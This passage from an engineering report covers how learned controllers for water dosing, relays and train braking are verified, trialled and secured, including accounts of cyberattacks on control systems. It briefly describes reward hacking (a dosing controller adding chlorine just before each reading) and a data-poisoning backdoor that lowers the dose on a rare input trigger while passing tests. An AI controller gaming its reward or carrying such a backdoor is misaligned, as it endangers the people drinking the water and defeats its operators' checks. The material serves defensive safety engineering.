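| 793 | 250 | 300 s | 53.0 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

For the largest grid, the true worst case with the penalty lies between 0.05, which a test produced, and 0.35, which the proof guarantees the network will not exceed. Operators usually keep voltages within 5% to 10% of normal, so a guarantee that permits another 35% is too weak to use. The result for line currents on the 57-bus grid was much better because the proof ruled out any violation.

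On the 793-bus grid, the penalty also increased training time from 20 hours to 28 and reduced the share of active power demand that the predictions matched at individual buses from 89.5% to 84.9%. Giraud and colleagues considered only demand between 60% and 100% of its nominal level, and did not cover limits on how quickly generators can change their output. A proof for the intact grid doesn't apply after a line goes out of service, because the equations for the currents change.

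A second design predicts generator settings instead of voltages, and its proof has a different gap: it covers the settings but not whether they would overload a line. A conventional solver has to calculate the resulting voltages and currents, and the verification tool can't analyze the solver's repeated calculations.

Ladner and colleagues report stronger results on a power-flow benchmark with networks of 4,000 to 680,000 parameters. The best tool proved 62 of the 69 properties and disproved 6. The whole benchmark had a six-hour limit, or about five minutes per property. However, these properties cover only small changes around a demand pattern with a known safe solution, so they are easier to prove than a guarantee for every level of demand.

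### What a proof leaves out

A proof that the dose always lies between 1 and 4 milligrams per litre doesn't show that the dose is right, since a network that always returned 2 would pass. The PLC's fixed limits also make such a proof unnecessary. Giraud and colleagues make a similar point about power grids, where software can clamp generator settings to their limits but can't do the same for voltages and line currents.

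Proofs are more useful for properties that a clamp can't enforce. For example, an engineer might want to prove that the dose never falls when the water uses up more chlorine and everything else stays the same. The 2026 competition included properties of this kind for networks that predict wear in aircraft parts, and seven tools solved all 62 properties in that benchmark.

The proof also assumes that the inputs are accurate. If a clogged sensor reads too low, the network can satisfy the property and still set a dangerous dose. Engineers can widen the input region to allow for sensor error and small deliberate manipulations of the inputs, but this makes the proof harder.

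Most of these proofs cover a single decision, but a controller's decisions affect its later inputs. To show that a control loop settles, engineers look for a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that falls at every step until the process reaches its target. In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) trained a controller and a Lyapunov function together, then verified a region of starting states from which the process settles. They demonstrated the method on a pendulum and a path-following system, both far simpler and much easier to model than a water plant.

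One major advantage of proofs is that engineers can repeat them after retraining a network. A tool can check the same properties again in minutes, whereas engineers can't repeat 30 years of operation. The competition's new specification format can also describe properties of several networks at once. An engineer could use a tool to try to prove that the new network's dose never differs from the old one's by more than 0.1 milligrams per litre in ordinary conditions. If the proof succeeded, much of the old network's record would still be relevant.

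### From simulation to hardware

Engineers usually introduce a learned controller in stages, so that each stage can reveal a different kind of mistake before the next stage, where mistakes have more serious consequences. Simulation comes first because it is inexpensive and can safely repeat dangerous conditions, such as flooding a simulated plant every hour.

Many random simulations may include few difficult cases. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a simulated delivery vehicle that had to reach its destination on at least 60% of its missions and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. In 500 random trials, it reached its destination 60.8% of the time and spent an average of 15.5 steps in unsafe zones. In 250 trials that began close to an obstacle, it reached its destination 57.6% of the time and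 averaged 23.5 steps in those zones.

The targeted trials were well worth doing, but there were too few of them to establish whether either true success rate is above 60%. The measured rates are uncertain by about 4 to 6 percentage points. The limit on time in unsafe zones applies to every mission, so the average is also the wrong measure, since an average of 15.5 steps can include missions with 40.

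The next step is hardware-in-the-loop testing, in which engineers run the finished software on the actual controller and connect it to a simulator that produces the electrical signals of real sensors. This can reveal late outputs and simple mismatches, such as a network that sends the dose in milligrams per litre to a PLC programmed for grams per hour. For a protection relay, the simulator supplies the currents of a short circuit and measures how long the relay takes to trip.

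These tests run at the speed of the real equipment. Running 1,500 relay tests of 10 seconds each takes just over four hours, but running 1,500 dosing emergencies of six hours each takes more than a year. A water company would probably run most of its emergencies in a faster simulation and repeat only the hardest on the real controller. In both cases, the result depends on whether the simulator behaves like the actual plant.

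### Shadow operation

In shadow operation, the learned component receives live data and produces answers but does not control the equipment. Engineers compare its answers with what the existing controller or the operators did. This tests the component on real noise, missing readings and unusual weather without its mistakes harming anyone.

Shadow operation works particularly well for a protection relay. After each disturbance, engineers can examine the recorded currents and determine whether the learned relay should have tripped. They can also judge whether a braking supervisor would have applied the brakes in time. A dosing controller is harder to judge. If the model recommends 2.4 milligrams per litre and the operator chooses 2.0, the downstream chlorine sensor shows only the effect of 2.0. Shadow operation also can't show whether the model's own corrections would make the chlorine level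 swing up and down, because those corrections never reach the water.

The record may also consist mostly of easy cases. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose a method for gathering evidence in shadow mode or behind a safety monitor that addresses this problem. It divides the operating conditions into situations, such as rain at night, and keeps a separate count of successes and failures for each. With *r* successes, *s* failures and a neutral starting assumption, the estimated chance of success is

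(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

The method also calculates uncertainty as 2 / (r + s + 2), which shrinks as evidence accumulates. To get an overall estimate, it weights each situation by how often it occurs. If the system estimates an 80% probability of rain, the method adds 0.8 of each result to the count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather.

Herd and colleagues first tested the method on 5,000 simulated cycles in eight situations with known failure rates, and the estimates moved towards the true values. They then applied it to a network that detects people in photographs of roads:

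| Situation | People detected | People missed | Estimated chance of detection | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.0833 |

The overall figure looks precise, but it doesn't show that the detector performs very poorly in fog. When the team combined the separate situations into one estimate, the result was still 65.3%, but with 21 times the uncertainty of the simple total. An engineer could collect more images of fog or avoid using the detector in fog.

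The photographs already had labels for the correct answers and the weather, so the experiment did not test live shadow operation. The method also assumes a fixed failure rate in each situation and gives old results the same weight as new ones, so it can miss drift. It can't account for a situation that nobody has defined. The number of situations multiplies quickly. K-water's ten types of water, four seasons and three levels of flow would make 120 combinations, and many would have almost no data.

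The starting assumption matters most when there is little data. A detector that has encountered one truck in fog at night and missed it gets an estimated success rate of 33%, and a detector with no record gets 50%. Neither estimate would be a sensible basis for a safety decision unless its uncertainty were reported with it.

### Limited and wider authority

After shadow operation, the plant can give the component a small amount of control. It might let the dosing model move the set point up to 0.1 milligrams per litre from the operator's choice, on weekdays when experienced staff are present. Engineers can then see for the first time how the water responds to the model's adjustments.

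If this goes well, the plant can let the component make larger changes, then run on night shifts, then run during storms. Before each step, the team should write down what would count as success and what would make it go back a step. Otherwise, the team will be tempted to explain away a bad week. Operator interventions and monitor takeovers are much more frequent than accidents, so they provide evidence sooner.

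Evidence from one step only partly supports the next. A year of safe corrections of 0.1 milligrams per litre is little evidence that corrections of 1 milligram per litre are safe, because the larger corrections could cause much larger swings. Yokogawa's announcement about the Fadhili gas plant did not include the results that justified each of the three phases.

A relay is harder to introduce gradually because it either trips the line or doesn't, but a utility could start on a line whose loss would affect few customers. A learned component that drives a train can begin by making small speed adjustments on an empty test track, while conventional supervision keeps control of the emergency brakes.

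### How a safety case joins the evidence

A safety case links all these results to a decision. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. For example, a plant might claim that its conventional cut-out fails on no more than one demand in 500. The evidence is a record of component failures and a log of tests every four months. The argument is the formula PFD ≈ λT/2 and the reasons to believe its assumptions hold.

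Lee and colleagues argue that safety cases for traditional engineering depend on stable designs and known ways of failing, while AI developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. A supplier may also update a model without the owner being able to keep the version that the safety case describes. Operators therefore have a strong reason to insist on a fixed version of any model that affects a physical process.

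There may also be no known correct answer to compare the model's output with. Developers then often argue that the AI is no worse than the existing method. A water company could compare its dosing model with laboratory tests and operators' decisions, but the comparison proves safety only if the old method was safe enough. Lee and colleagues propose templates for many kinds of AI, and their case study is a system that evaluates government tenders, so a plant would have to extend the templates to cover physical hazards.

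AMLAS, a method for assuring machine learning in autonomous systems, sets out a more detailed sequence of six stages, which cover the scope of the safety case, the safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces part of the safety argument and the evidence for it. After a failure, the team returns to an earlier stage.

AMLAS assumes that developers train a model on a fixed set of examples. Imrie and colleagues adapted it as AMLAS-RL for reinforcement learning, in which a controller creates its own training data by trying actions. The data stage therefore produces plans for training, internal testing and independent verification. Developers must also justify the simulator and look for reward hacking, in which the controller earns a high score by doing something undesirable. For example, a dosing controller rewarded for saving chemicals and for good sensor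 readings might learn to add chlorine just before each reading.

### A safety case for an AI that adjusts the chlorine dose

Suppose a water company wants a neural network to adjust the chlorine set point. The main claim is that dangerous water leaves the plant no more often than the company's tolerable limit. It rests on four smaller claims:

| Claim | Main evidence | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
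| The set point always stays between 1 and 4 milligrams per litre | Review and tests of the PLC program | Somebody later widens the limits |
| The network causes a dangerous chlorine level at most 0.1 times a year | Simulation, shadow operation, limited authority | The record includes too few storms and floods |
| Independent protection stops the pump or closes the outlet, and fails on at most 1 demand in 500 | Component failure records and regular tests | The protection shares a sensor with the network |
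| The evidence still applies | A fixed model, checks for drift, new tests after retraining | The river changes too slowly for the checks to detect |

The second claim is the weakest. The PLC's limits don't guarantee it, because 1 milligram per litre may be far too little in a flood. Suppose the network spends three years in shadow operation and handles all 15 storms correctly. At 95% confidence, it could still make a dangerous mistake in up to 18% of storms. With five storms a year, that would be nearly one mistake a year, about nine times the claimed rate.

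To support the claim from real storms alone, the company would need records of about 150 storms, which would take 30 years to collect. Simulated storms can shorten that time, but only if somebody shows that the simulator predicts real storm water accurately. The company could test the simulator by comparing its predictions with the records of the 15 storms.

Making a smaller claim would be safer for the first few years. The network could set the dose in ordinary water and hand over to the older, laboratory-based method when a storm begins. The company would lose some of the benefit, since a fast response to sudden changes is one of the main attractions of AI dosing. It would also have to keep its staff in practice with that older method.

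### Confirmation bias

A common objection to safety cases is that they encourage confirmation bias. Engineers who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook evidence against it. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has long made this criticism, and argues that engineers should try to show how a system could be unsafe.

The loss of a British Nimrod patrol aircraft in 2006, which killed 14 people, strongly supports the objection. The aircraft had a safety case, but the official inquiry found that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown successfully for 30 years, and had treated the work largely as paperwork. A water company could make the same mistake with a dosing model after several years without an incident.

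Defenders of safety cases reply that the fault lies in how people use them. A written argument exposes assumptions that a completed checklist may conceal, so outsiders can challenge them. Writers can also be required to list and answer defeaters, which are specific reasons a claim might be false. An obvious defeater for the dosing model would be that the simulator has never reproduced a real flood.

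Another safeguard is to have people who did not build the system test it. In AMLAS-RL, an independent team writes the verification plan, and the developers can't see it while they work. In the delivery vehicle example, the developers ran 1,000 random trials and concluded that the vehicle met its requirements. The independent team proposed the trials that began near an obstacle, and those trials cast doubt on the developers' conclusion.

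These replies seem right, but they depend on how independent the second team is. If it reports to the manager who promised the savings, it may choose easier tests. Verification software is harder to influence because it reports any counterexample it finds. But people still choose the property to check and the range of inputs, and a team that wants a pass can leave floods out of that range.

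## What cyberattacks on control systems have done

Failure rates and test records describe how a system performs when nobody is attacking it, but an attacker can deliberately create a situation that the tests left out. So far, attacks on control systems have mostly caused short outages and little lasting damage. The attacks on US water systems in July 2026 fit that pattern but disrupted an unusually large number of sites at once.

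### What operators lose

Engineers classify attacks by what happens to the people running the process. Suppose an intruder gets into the control system of the dosing pump's plant:

- If operators lose sight of the process, their screens freeze or go blank. The PLC may still be dosing correctly, but somebody has to walk to the pump to find out.
- If they lose command of it, they can watch the chlorine rise, but the stop button on the screen does nothing. Somebody has to switch the pump off by hand.
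- If they see false readings, the screens show a normal 2 milligrams per litre while the intruder runs the pump at several times that dose. Nobody goes to the pump, because nothing seems wrong.

False readings are the most dangerous because staff notice the other two problems quickly. Suppose treated water takes four hours to reach the first customers, and staff test a sample by hand every eight hours. If the false readings begin at a random time, there is a 50% chance that overdosed water reaches customers before the next test. A learned controller using the same readings would respond to them as if they were real.

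An attack on a safety instrumented system (SIS) may have no visible effect until the plant needs the system's protection.

### Stuxnet, Ukraine and Triton

The best-known attack using false readings is Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010. It changed the speed of uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran while operators' screens showed recordings of normal operation. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American think tank, estimated that the worm destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges.

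In December 2015, intruders took over the control screens at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened circuit breakers. About 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours. Operators could no longer control the network remotely, but the breakers still worked, so crews drove to the substations and closed them by hand.

A year later, malicious software opened breakers at a transmission substation near Kyiv and cut off part of the city for about an hour. The software also tried to disable protection relays, but that component failed. The security firm Dragos later argued that the attackers had wanted staff to restore power without working relays, so that the next surge would damage equipment. Dragos inferred this intention, but its analysis shows why the length of a blackout can be a poor measure of an attack's danger.

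In the Triton attack of 2017, intruders at a Saudi petrochemical plant installed malicious software on the controllers of its safety instrumented system, the plant's last line of protection. The controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down safely, which led to the discovery of the attack. If the intruders had made no mistake, the plant could have kept running with a safety system that no longer protected it.

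### Estimating the worst outcome in advance

Operators can't calculate the chance of a serious attack the way they calculate how often a relay contact sticks, because too few such attacks are on record. They therefore identify the worst outcomes software could cause and ask what physical device would still prevent them.

Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, developed a method called consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering. A team lists the few events the organisation could not tolerate, works out what an attacker would need to cause each one, and changes the design. Ed Marszal of Kenexis helped write a shorter method for process plants, which reuses the plant's existing hazard analysis. For each hazardous event, the team asks whether somebody could cause the initial failure through software, and whether every protection also depends on software. If both are true,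 the team adds a protection that software can't change, such as a mechanical relief valve.

| Example | Worst outcome | Physical protection | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dosing pump | Chlorine overdose, with the alarm and cut-out disabled | A pump too small to deliver a dangerous dose | The same amount of chlorine is more concentrated when less water flows |
| Protection relay | Fault current keeps flowing and wrecks equipment | A second relay with mechanical parts and no software | It can't undo a false trip |
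| Braking supervision | A train passes a red signal at speed | A trackside arm that opens the train's brake valve, as on some metros | Software may control the arm |

A pump that can deliver at most 2,000 grams of chlorine an hour can't raise the dose above 4 milligrams per litre when the water flows at 500 cubic metres an hour, whatever the PLC commands. But if the intruder also cuts the flow to 100 cubic metres an hour, the dose can reach 20 milligrams per litre. The team therefore has to consider the pump and the water valves together.

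Physical limits are valuable because an attack can invalidate the usual safety calculation. In the earlier analysis, the alarm and cut-out kept overdoses to 0.00002 a year. Suppose there is also a 1 in 100 chance each year that an intruder raises the dose and disables both protections. Overdoses would then happen about 0.01 times a year, 500 times the tolerable frequency. A cut-out with a higher SIL would not help, because its failure rate covers accidents and not sabotage. The 1 in 100 is a guess, as any real operator's figure would be, but a smaller pump limits the dose whatever the true figure is.

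The chlorine scenario is realistic, at least as something attackers aim to do. *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists an attempt in April 2020 to poison Israeli water by raising chlorine levels. A team that considered only poisoning would miss other dangers. Chris Hughes, a water operator in Vermont, said that after talking to security experts he also worried that a hacker could burst a pipe by making the pressure swing up and down.

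### The July 2026 attacks on US water systems

On a Monday morning in late July 2026, an operator in Braham, Minnesota, found that the pump at the water treatment plant was not working. *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front in the Iran war?* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that the city asked its roughly 1,700 residents to save water while it drew on a storage tank. Workers took manual control of the pump and restored the flow within a couple of hours. City officials found no physical damage and no effect on water quality, according to WaterWorld's *Multiple Minnesota water utilities investigate coordinated cyberattack*.

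Other towns had similar problems. Plymouth, Minnesota, lost communication with two water towers and several lift stations, which pump wastewater to a higher level. Maple Plain found a problem in its automated controls and briefly declared a state of emergency. In Clayton County, near Atlanta, a pump station failed overnight, and officials told residents to boil their water.

On 30 July, the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) described attacks on programmable logic controllers (PLCs) in *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). Attackers had reached the PLCs over the internet and changed their settings, so operators could no longer monitor them and in some cases could not control the equipment. Some sites lost water pressure and others flooded. Low pressure is a health risk because untreated groundwater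 can seep into the pipes, so a stopped pump can lead to a boil-water notice even if nobody has changed the chlorine dose.

The harm depended partly on whether the PLC controlled equipment or only monitored it, and on whether staff could switch to manual operation. A same-day alert from CISA (2026) confirmed that some utilities had issued boil-water notices and that some were operating manually for a sustained period, so Braham's two hours were not typical of every site.

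Most of the reported attacks left operators unable to monitor or control their equipment. At least one organisation, however, told the FBI that somebody had altered the programs on its PLCs at several sites. This is more worrying because an altered program can run unnoticed for months, whereas staff usually notice a lockout quickly.

The attackers seem to have needed little skill. According to McLaughlin, they targeted devices that anyone could reach over the internet, some with passwords unchanged since installation. CISA warned that even well-run utilities could be exposed through cellular modems that a supplier had installed and nobody had recorded.

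### How many systems the attackers reached

The published totals differ mainly because they count different things. The FBI and EPA counted states where utilities had reported incidents to the FBI, while CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* relied on unnamed sources. *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems* (Musheno, 2026) combined press reports with CSIS analysis. Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran's Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026) gives the resulting figures for each state, which total 55. CISA later gave the largest number, reported in SC Media's *Over 100 US water utilities had cyberattacks in July, says CISA*.

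| Date | Source | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | FBI and EPA | At least 7 states | States with incidents reported to the FBI |
| 5 August | CBS News | At least 12 states | States with reported attacks |
| 18 August | Musheno | 55 attacks in 9 states | Attacks identified from press reports and analysis |
| Later | CISA | More than 100 systems | Internet-exposed water systems that attackers targeted |

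CISA's total refers to "internet-exposed systems" in the water sector, according to the agency's wording quoted in CPO Magazine, but SC Media wrote "water utilities" in its headline. One utility might have several such systems, and an attacker can target a system without disrupting it.

Minnesota accounts for 36 of the 55 attacks, but that count also needs careful interpretation. According to Fortune (2026), the state's IT agency said an "impacted" system was one where investigators had confirmed malicious activity. By 30 July, no Minnesota community was still asking residents to change how they used water. CSIS rated the Georgia pump station attack medium in severity and all the others medium-low or low.

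Small Wars Journal suggests that the attackers chose Minnesota for its prominence in that year's US elections. A simpler explanation is that many small utilities there may have used the same contractor. The FBI and EPA noted that third parties had set up similar networks for several victims, so a weakness in one could be present in many others. A state that searches more thoroughly will also find more attacks.

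### The suspected Iranian link

The attacks came during a war between the United States and Iran, and officials quickly suspected Iran. Investigators thought Iranian hackers were probably responsible, but cautioned that the assessment was preliminary and that someone could be impersonating them, according to a New York Times report summarised in SEJ's *US Sees Iran Likely Behind Cyberattack on 30+ Minnesota Water Systems*.

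The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that by 10 August the intelligence agencies were confident that Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps was behind the campaign. The government still made no formal attribution, partly because of disagreement over which group within the Guard had carried out the attacks. One of the sources said officials may also have been reluctant to contradict President Trump, who had blamed the states and said he did not think Iran was responsible.

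Accounts also conflict on whether anyone claimed responsibility. CSIS writes that CyberAv3ngers, a group with suspected links to the Guard, did. McLaughlin reported on 12 August that neither the Iranian government nor any well-known Iranian hacking group, including CyberAv3ngers, had claimed it. The claim may have come later, but it would still be weak evidence because, according to CSIS, Iranian groups sometimes exaggerate what they have done.

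The evidence for an earlier campaign is firmer. In *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), seven US agencies, including the FBI and CISA, formally blamed Iranian-affiliated hackers. Since at least March 2026, the hackers had disrupted PLCs in local government, water and energy, and caused financial loss in a few cases. They manipulated the data on operators' screens. Their changes also disabled alarm and shutdown functions, so equipment could enter an unsafe state without warning. At one site, the altered program kept the normal functions but overrode the instructions that maintained safe limits.

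This earlier campaign was smaller than the July attacks but potentially much more dangerous, because it both falsified readings and disabled protection. The agencies updated their warning on 22 July, five days before utilities began reporting the new attacks to the FBI. The agencies also mentioned a campaign that began in 2023, in which CyberAv3ngers compromised at least 75 devices.

Iran was therefore probably responsible for the July attacks, but this has not been established. Who was responsible matters for insurance as well as diplomacy, because some policies exclude war and state-backed attacks.

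### A British generator and Polish energy sites

In August 2026 the Telegraph reported that hackers affiliated with Iran had shut down a British power plant for four days in July. The government confirmed an incident at "a small-scale energy generator" but said that the wider energy system was never at risk (Irish Times, 2026). The National Cyber Security Centre had apparently received no reports of outages from regulated power station operators. According to The Record, nobody lost power.

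That makes it reasonable to accept that something happened at a small plant. The four-day length and the Iranian link are less certain. SecurityWeek points out that other newspapers' later stories relied largely on the Telegraph and that official sources provided almost no information. The government has not formally blamed anyone, according to The Next Web's *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days*. It is also unclear whether the attackers stopped the generator or its owner switched it off as a precaution. A precautionary shutdown would suggest that staff still had control.

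The Polish attack is much better documented. On 29 December 2025, attackers hit at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a heat and power plant that supplied almost half a million customers. CERT Polska, the national cyber incident response team, published an investigation a month later. The attackers damaged control and communication equipment at the wind and solar farms, and grid operators lost contact with them. The farms kept generating electricity, and an attempt to destroy data at the heat and power plant did not interrupt the heating.

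The physical effects are fairly clear, but the attackers' identity is less clear. Investigators pointed to Russia, but CERT Polska and private security firms named different groups. Newsday reported that Poland was among four northern European countries that warned of Russian-linked attacks on infrastructure such as power plants and dams.

The Polish farms could keep running because their local controllers did not need constant instructions from the grid operator. But on a windy day with low demand, the operator might need to tell them to produce less, so losing contact with 30 farms then would be more serious than on an ordinary winter afternoon.

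### AI-generated scripts

In August 2026 five US agencies warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) that attackers were using AI to write scripts for breaking into Siemens controllers at US sites. The attackers disguised the scripts as legitimate monitoring tools. The targets included a range of controllers that Siemens sells for safety functions. The sectors most affected included energy, water, chemicals and food.

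The agencies judged that the attackers were probably exploring their targets and preparing for later disruption. They did not report that the scripts had stopped a process or hurt anyone. They wrote that AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to build such tools, but gave no figures and did not explain how they knew that AI had written the scripts. The warning is strong evidence that attackers use AI against control systems, but weaker evidence of how much AI helps them.

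AI's role in the other attacks of that summer is easy to overstate. Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026) mentions the water attacks and the British shutdown while describing how AI makes utilities easier to hack, but the July alerts from the FBI, EPA and CISA do not mention AI. An attacker hardly needs AI to get into a controller that is on the open internet and still has its original password.

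AI may help attackers more with harder targets. To cause serious damage, an attacker usually has to understand the physical process, including which valve matters, what the safe limits are and which protections would respond. That knowledge used to require specialists and months of study.

Even if AI can supply that knowledge, a planned attack can still fail when it is carried out. If a plan has eight steps and each has a 90% chance of working at a real plant, where records are out of date and equipment behaves unexpectedly, the whole plan works about 43% of the time. Those odds might discourage an attacker who needs to damage one particular plant, but not one who is content to disrupt any 40 out of 100 similar plants. The July campaign looked more like the second case. Easier planning would therefore probably increase the danger to small utilities first, because it would make each one worth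 an attacker's time.

### Why the damage has been limited

Restraint by the attackers is one of several possible reasons why so many intrusions have done so little physical harm. Small Wars Journal describes one view of the July campaign, that Iran was deliberately signalling what it could do without using its full capability. The other view is that the attacks were an escalation and roughly the most Iran could manage. The earlier Iranian campaign doesn't fully support either view. The attackers disabled alarms and shutdown functions, which is hard to call restraint, but the agencies reported disruption and financial loss, not injuries.

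The design of the plants also helped. Braham had water in a tank and staff who could run the pump by hand. Ukraine's crews could close breakers at the substations, and Triton's target had a safety system that shut down when it detected a fault. None of these protections depended on recognising the attacker. They will weaken if operators remove manual controls, lose practice using them, or connect safety systems to the same network as everything else.

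The record is also too short to be reassuring. Even if none of the 55 attacks in Musheno's count made anyone ill, as many as about 5% of similar attacks could still do so, at 95% confidence, by the reasoning used for failure-free tests. This limit would not apply to a group that wanted to poison people, because it assumes that future attackers behave like these ones.

CISA's larger total gives a rough idea of what share of attacks might have to be harmless. The United States has more than 150,000 water and wastewater systems. If attackers targeted 100 of them a year, an average system's chance of being attacked would be about 1 in 1,500, or 0.00067, a year. The dosing pump's tolerable limit is 0.00002 overdoses a year, so no more than about 1 in 33 attacks could lead to a dangerous dose, even if there were no accidental overdoses. A plant with a PLC on the open internet is much more likely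 than average to be attacked, so a far smaller share of attacks on it could be allowed to cause an overdose.

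## Securing the control system and the AI inside it

An intruder who gets into one part of a plant's controls can often get into others. Engineers have to limit what an intruder can reach, because making each device more reliable doesn't solve this problem. A machine-learning component makes intruders harder to contain because it needs data, updates and suppliers, each of which can give an attacker a way in.

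### How an attack breaks the safety calculation

The dosing pump's cut-out needed a PFD of 0.002, partly because operators would respond to the alarm nine times in ten. Suppose instead that an intruder takes over the controller once every ten years. If the alarm runs on the same system, the intruder can silence it too:

- Overdoses reach the cut-out 0.1 times a year instead of 0.01.
- The cut-out may fail with a probability of at most 0.00002 / 0.1 = 0.0002, which is SIL 3.
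- If the intruder can also disable the cut-out, it deserves no credit at all. Overdoses then happen 0.1 times a year, 5,000 times the tolerable frequency.

A clogged sensor led to the same figure of 0.0002. A second sensor can protect a plant against clogging, but a second device of the same make with the same password adds very little protection against an intruder.

Even if the cut-out's hardware never failed, at most 1 in 5,000 intruders who took over the controls could be allowed to disable it. No operator could show that the rate is that low, so the practical solution is to give intruders no way to reach the cut-out.

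Attackers can also choose when to act, whereas the formula PFD ≈ λT/2 assumes that faults and demands arrive at random. An intruder can disable the cut-out the day after its test, wait for a holiday weekend and then raise the dose. Altered software might work correctly during tests and fail at all other times, in which case more frequent testing would not help.

### Zones, conduits and security levels

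IEC 62443 is the main family of standards for securing industrial control systems. Under it, the owner divides the plant into zones (groups of equipment with the same security needs) and lists the conduits (the communication channels between zones). At the dosing plant, the cut-out could be one zone, the PLC and operator screens another, the server running the learned model a third, and the office network a fourth. Any connection that crosses a zone boundary and isn't a listed conduit is a mistake, like the forgotten cellular modems CISA warned about in July.

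The owner then gives each zone and conduit a target security level, which describes the attacker it should withstand:

| Security level | Protects against | Example at the dosing plant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accidental or casual misuse | An employee opens the wrong screen and changes the dose |
| 2 | Deliberate attack with simple methods, few resources and general skills | Somebody finds the PLC on the internet and tries the factory password |
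| 3 | Sophisticated attack with moderate resources and knowledge of control systems | A group writes software to alter the PLC's program |
| 4 | Sophisticated attack with extensive resources and strong motivation | A state spends months preparing to disable the cut-out and the controller together |

To choose the target, the team considers the worst that could happen in the zone and how likely it would be without countermeasures, then compares this risk with what the company can tolerate. IEC 62443 does not prescribe a formula for turning the gap between the two into a level. Some companies base the level on the size of the gap, and others base it on the attacker they need to withstand. The team can also set separate levels for different kinds of protection. A relay, for example, needs strong protection against altered settings but little protection against disclosure of its current readings.

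A security level requires certain features, such as unique accounts or protection against altered software. Unlike a SIL, it doesn't correspond to a failure rate, so nobody can say that level 3 means one successful attack in 1,000 years. The standard also distinguishes the target level from the level a product is capable of and the level the plant has achieved. For example, a PLC capable of level 2 doesn't achieve it if staff never change the factory password.

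AI makes it harder to choose a level because the levels depend on attackers' skills and resources. Thapa and colleagues found that AI can make it easier to adapt techniques for hacking office systems to industrial equipment, although attackers still need to understand the process and the site. Even so, a plant that chose level 2 because it expected only unskilled attackers should reconsider.

### One-way links and hardware limits

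The strongest conduit lets data leave a zone but not enter it. A data diode does this physically, typically with a light source at the plant's end of an optical fibre and a light detector at the other. An attacker who controls the office network can't send anything back through the fibre because the office end has no light source. The receiver also can't request lost data, so the sender has to repeat messages or add enough extra information to rebuild missing ones.

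CISA recommends one-way transfer when operational data goes to business networks, and more generally prefers pushing data out to an AI over giving the AI standing access to the plant. This works for a model that forecasts pump maintenance but not for one that sets the chlorine dose, because that model has to send the dose back to the PLC.

The company could let one number, the dose set point, back into the control system. Suppose the PLC accepts a new value every five minutes, rejects anything outside 1 to 4 milligrams per litre and limits each change to 0.1. An intruder who controls the model would need 100 minutes to raise the dose from 2 to 4. That gives staff some time to notice, but the limit also slows the response to a sudden storm.

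According to CISA, some industrial devices now have built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work. The agency advises owners to ask whether a device can run on site without one, and to insist on being able to switch off its AI features.

The safety system needs the most separation. It should have its own power supply and preferably its own programming laptop, since an infected laptop could carry an attack into a system that is otherwise fully isolated. If operators want to see its readings, a one-way link can send them to the control room. Some safety controllers also have a physical key switch that blocks changes to the program, but it doesn't block them if staff leave it in the programming position.

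Other hardware limits have no software to attack. A simple electrical circuit can cut the pump's power when the chlorine sensor's signal passes a fixed level, and no message from the PLC can reconnect it. But these limits are inflexible. A pump limited to 4 milligrams per litre, for example, could not deliver 5 if badly polluted water required it.

### Corrupted data, suppliers and documents

An attacker who can cause damage through the learned component may not need to break into the PLC. The attack can begin long before the plant switches the component on.

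In data poisoning, an attacker alters the examples a model learns from. Two years of readings taken every five minutes make about 210,000 records. If an attacker alters 200 of them, less than 0.1%, the model's average error may barely change, but the model could learn to set a low dose whenever a particular combination of temperature, flow and cloudiness appears. Thapa and colleagues note that a model with such a backdoor may pass its tests if the test data never include the trigger.

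Testing on more ordinary data would do little to reveal a backdoor, because the attacker can choose a combination of inputs that almost never occurs naturally. Attempting a mathematical proof is more likely to reveal it. If engineers try to prove that the chlorine dose never falls when the water uses up more chlorine, a verification tool searches the whole input range and may find the backdoor as a counterexample, but it can find only backdoors that violate a property someone thought to check.

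A compromised supplier can cause the same damage at many plants at once. If 40 water companies install the same corrupted update on the same night, none can rely on its neighbours for help or a warning. Signed software only partly solves this, because a valid signature shows that the file came from the supplier but does not rule out tampering before the supplier signed it. Thapa and colleagues similarly say that operators must combine records of a model's origin and components with tests of how the model behaves. A company could also wait a week after other plants install an update, but this works only if the fault appears within that week and some plants are willing to install it first.

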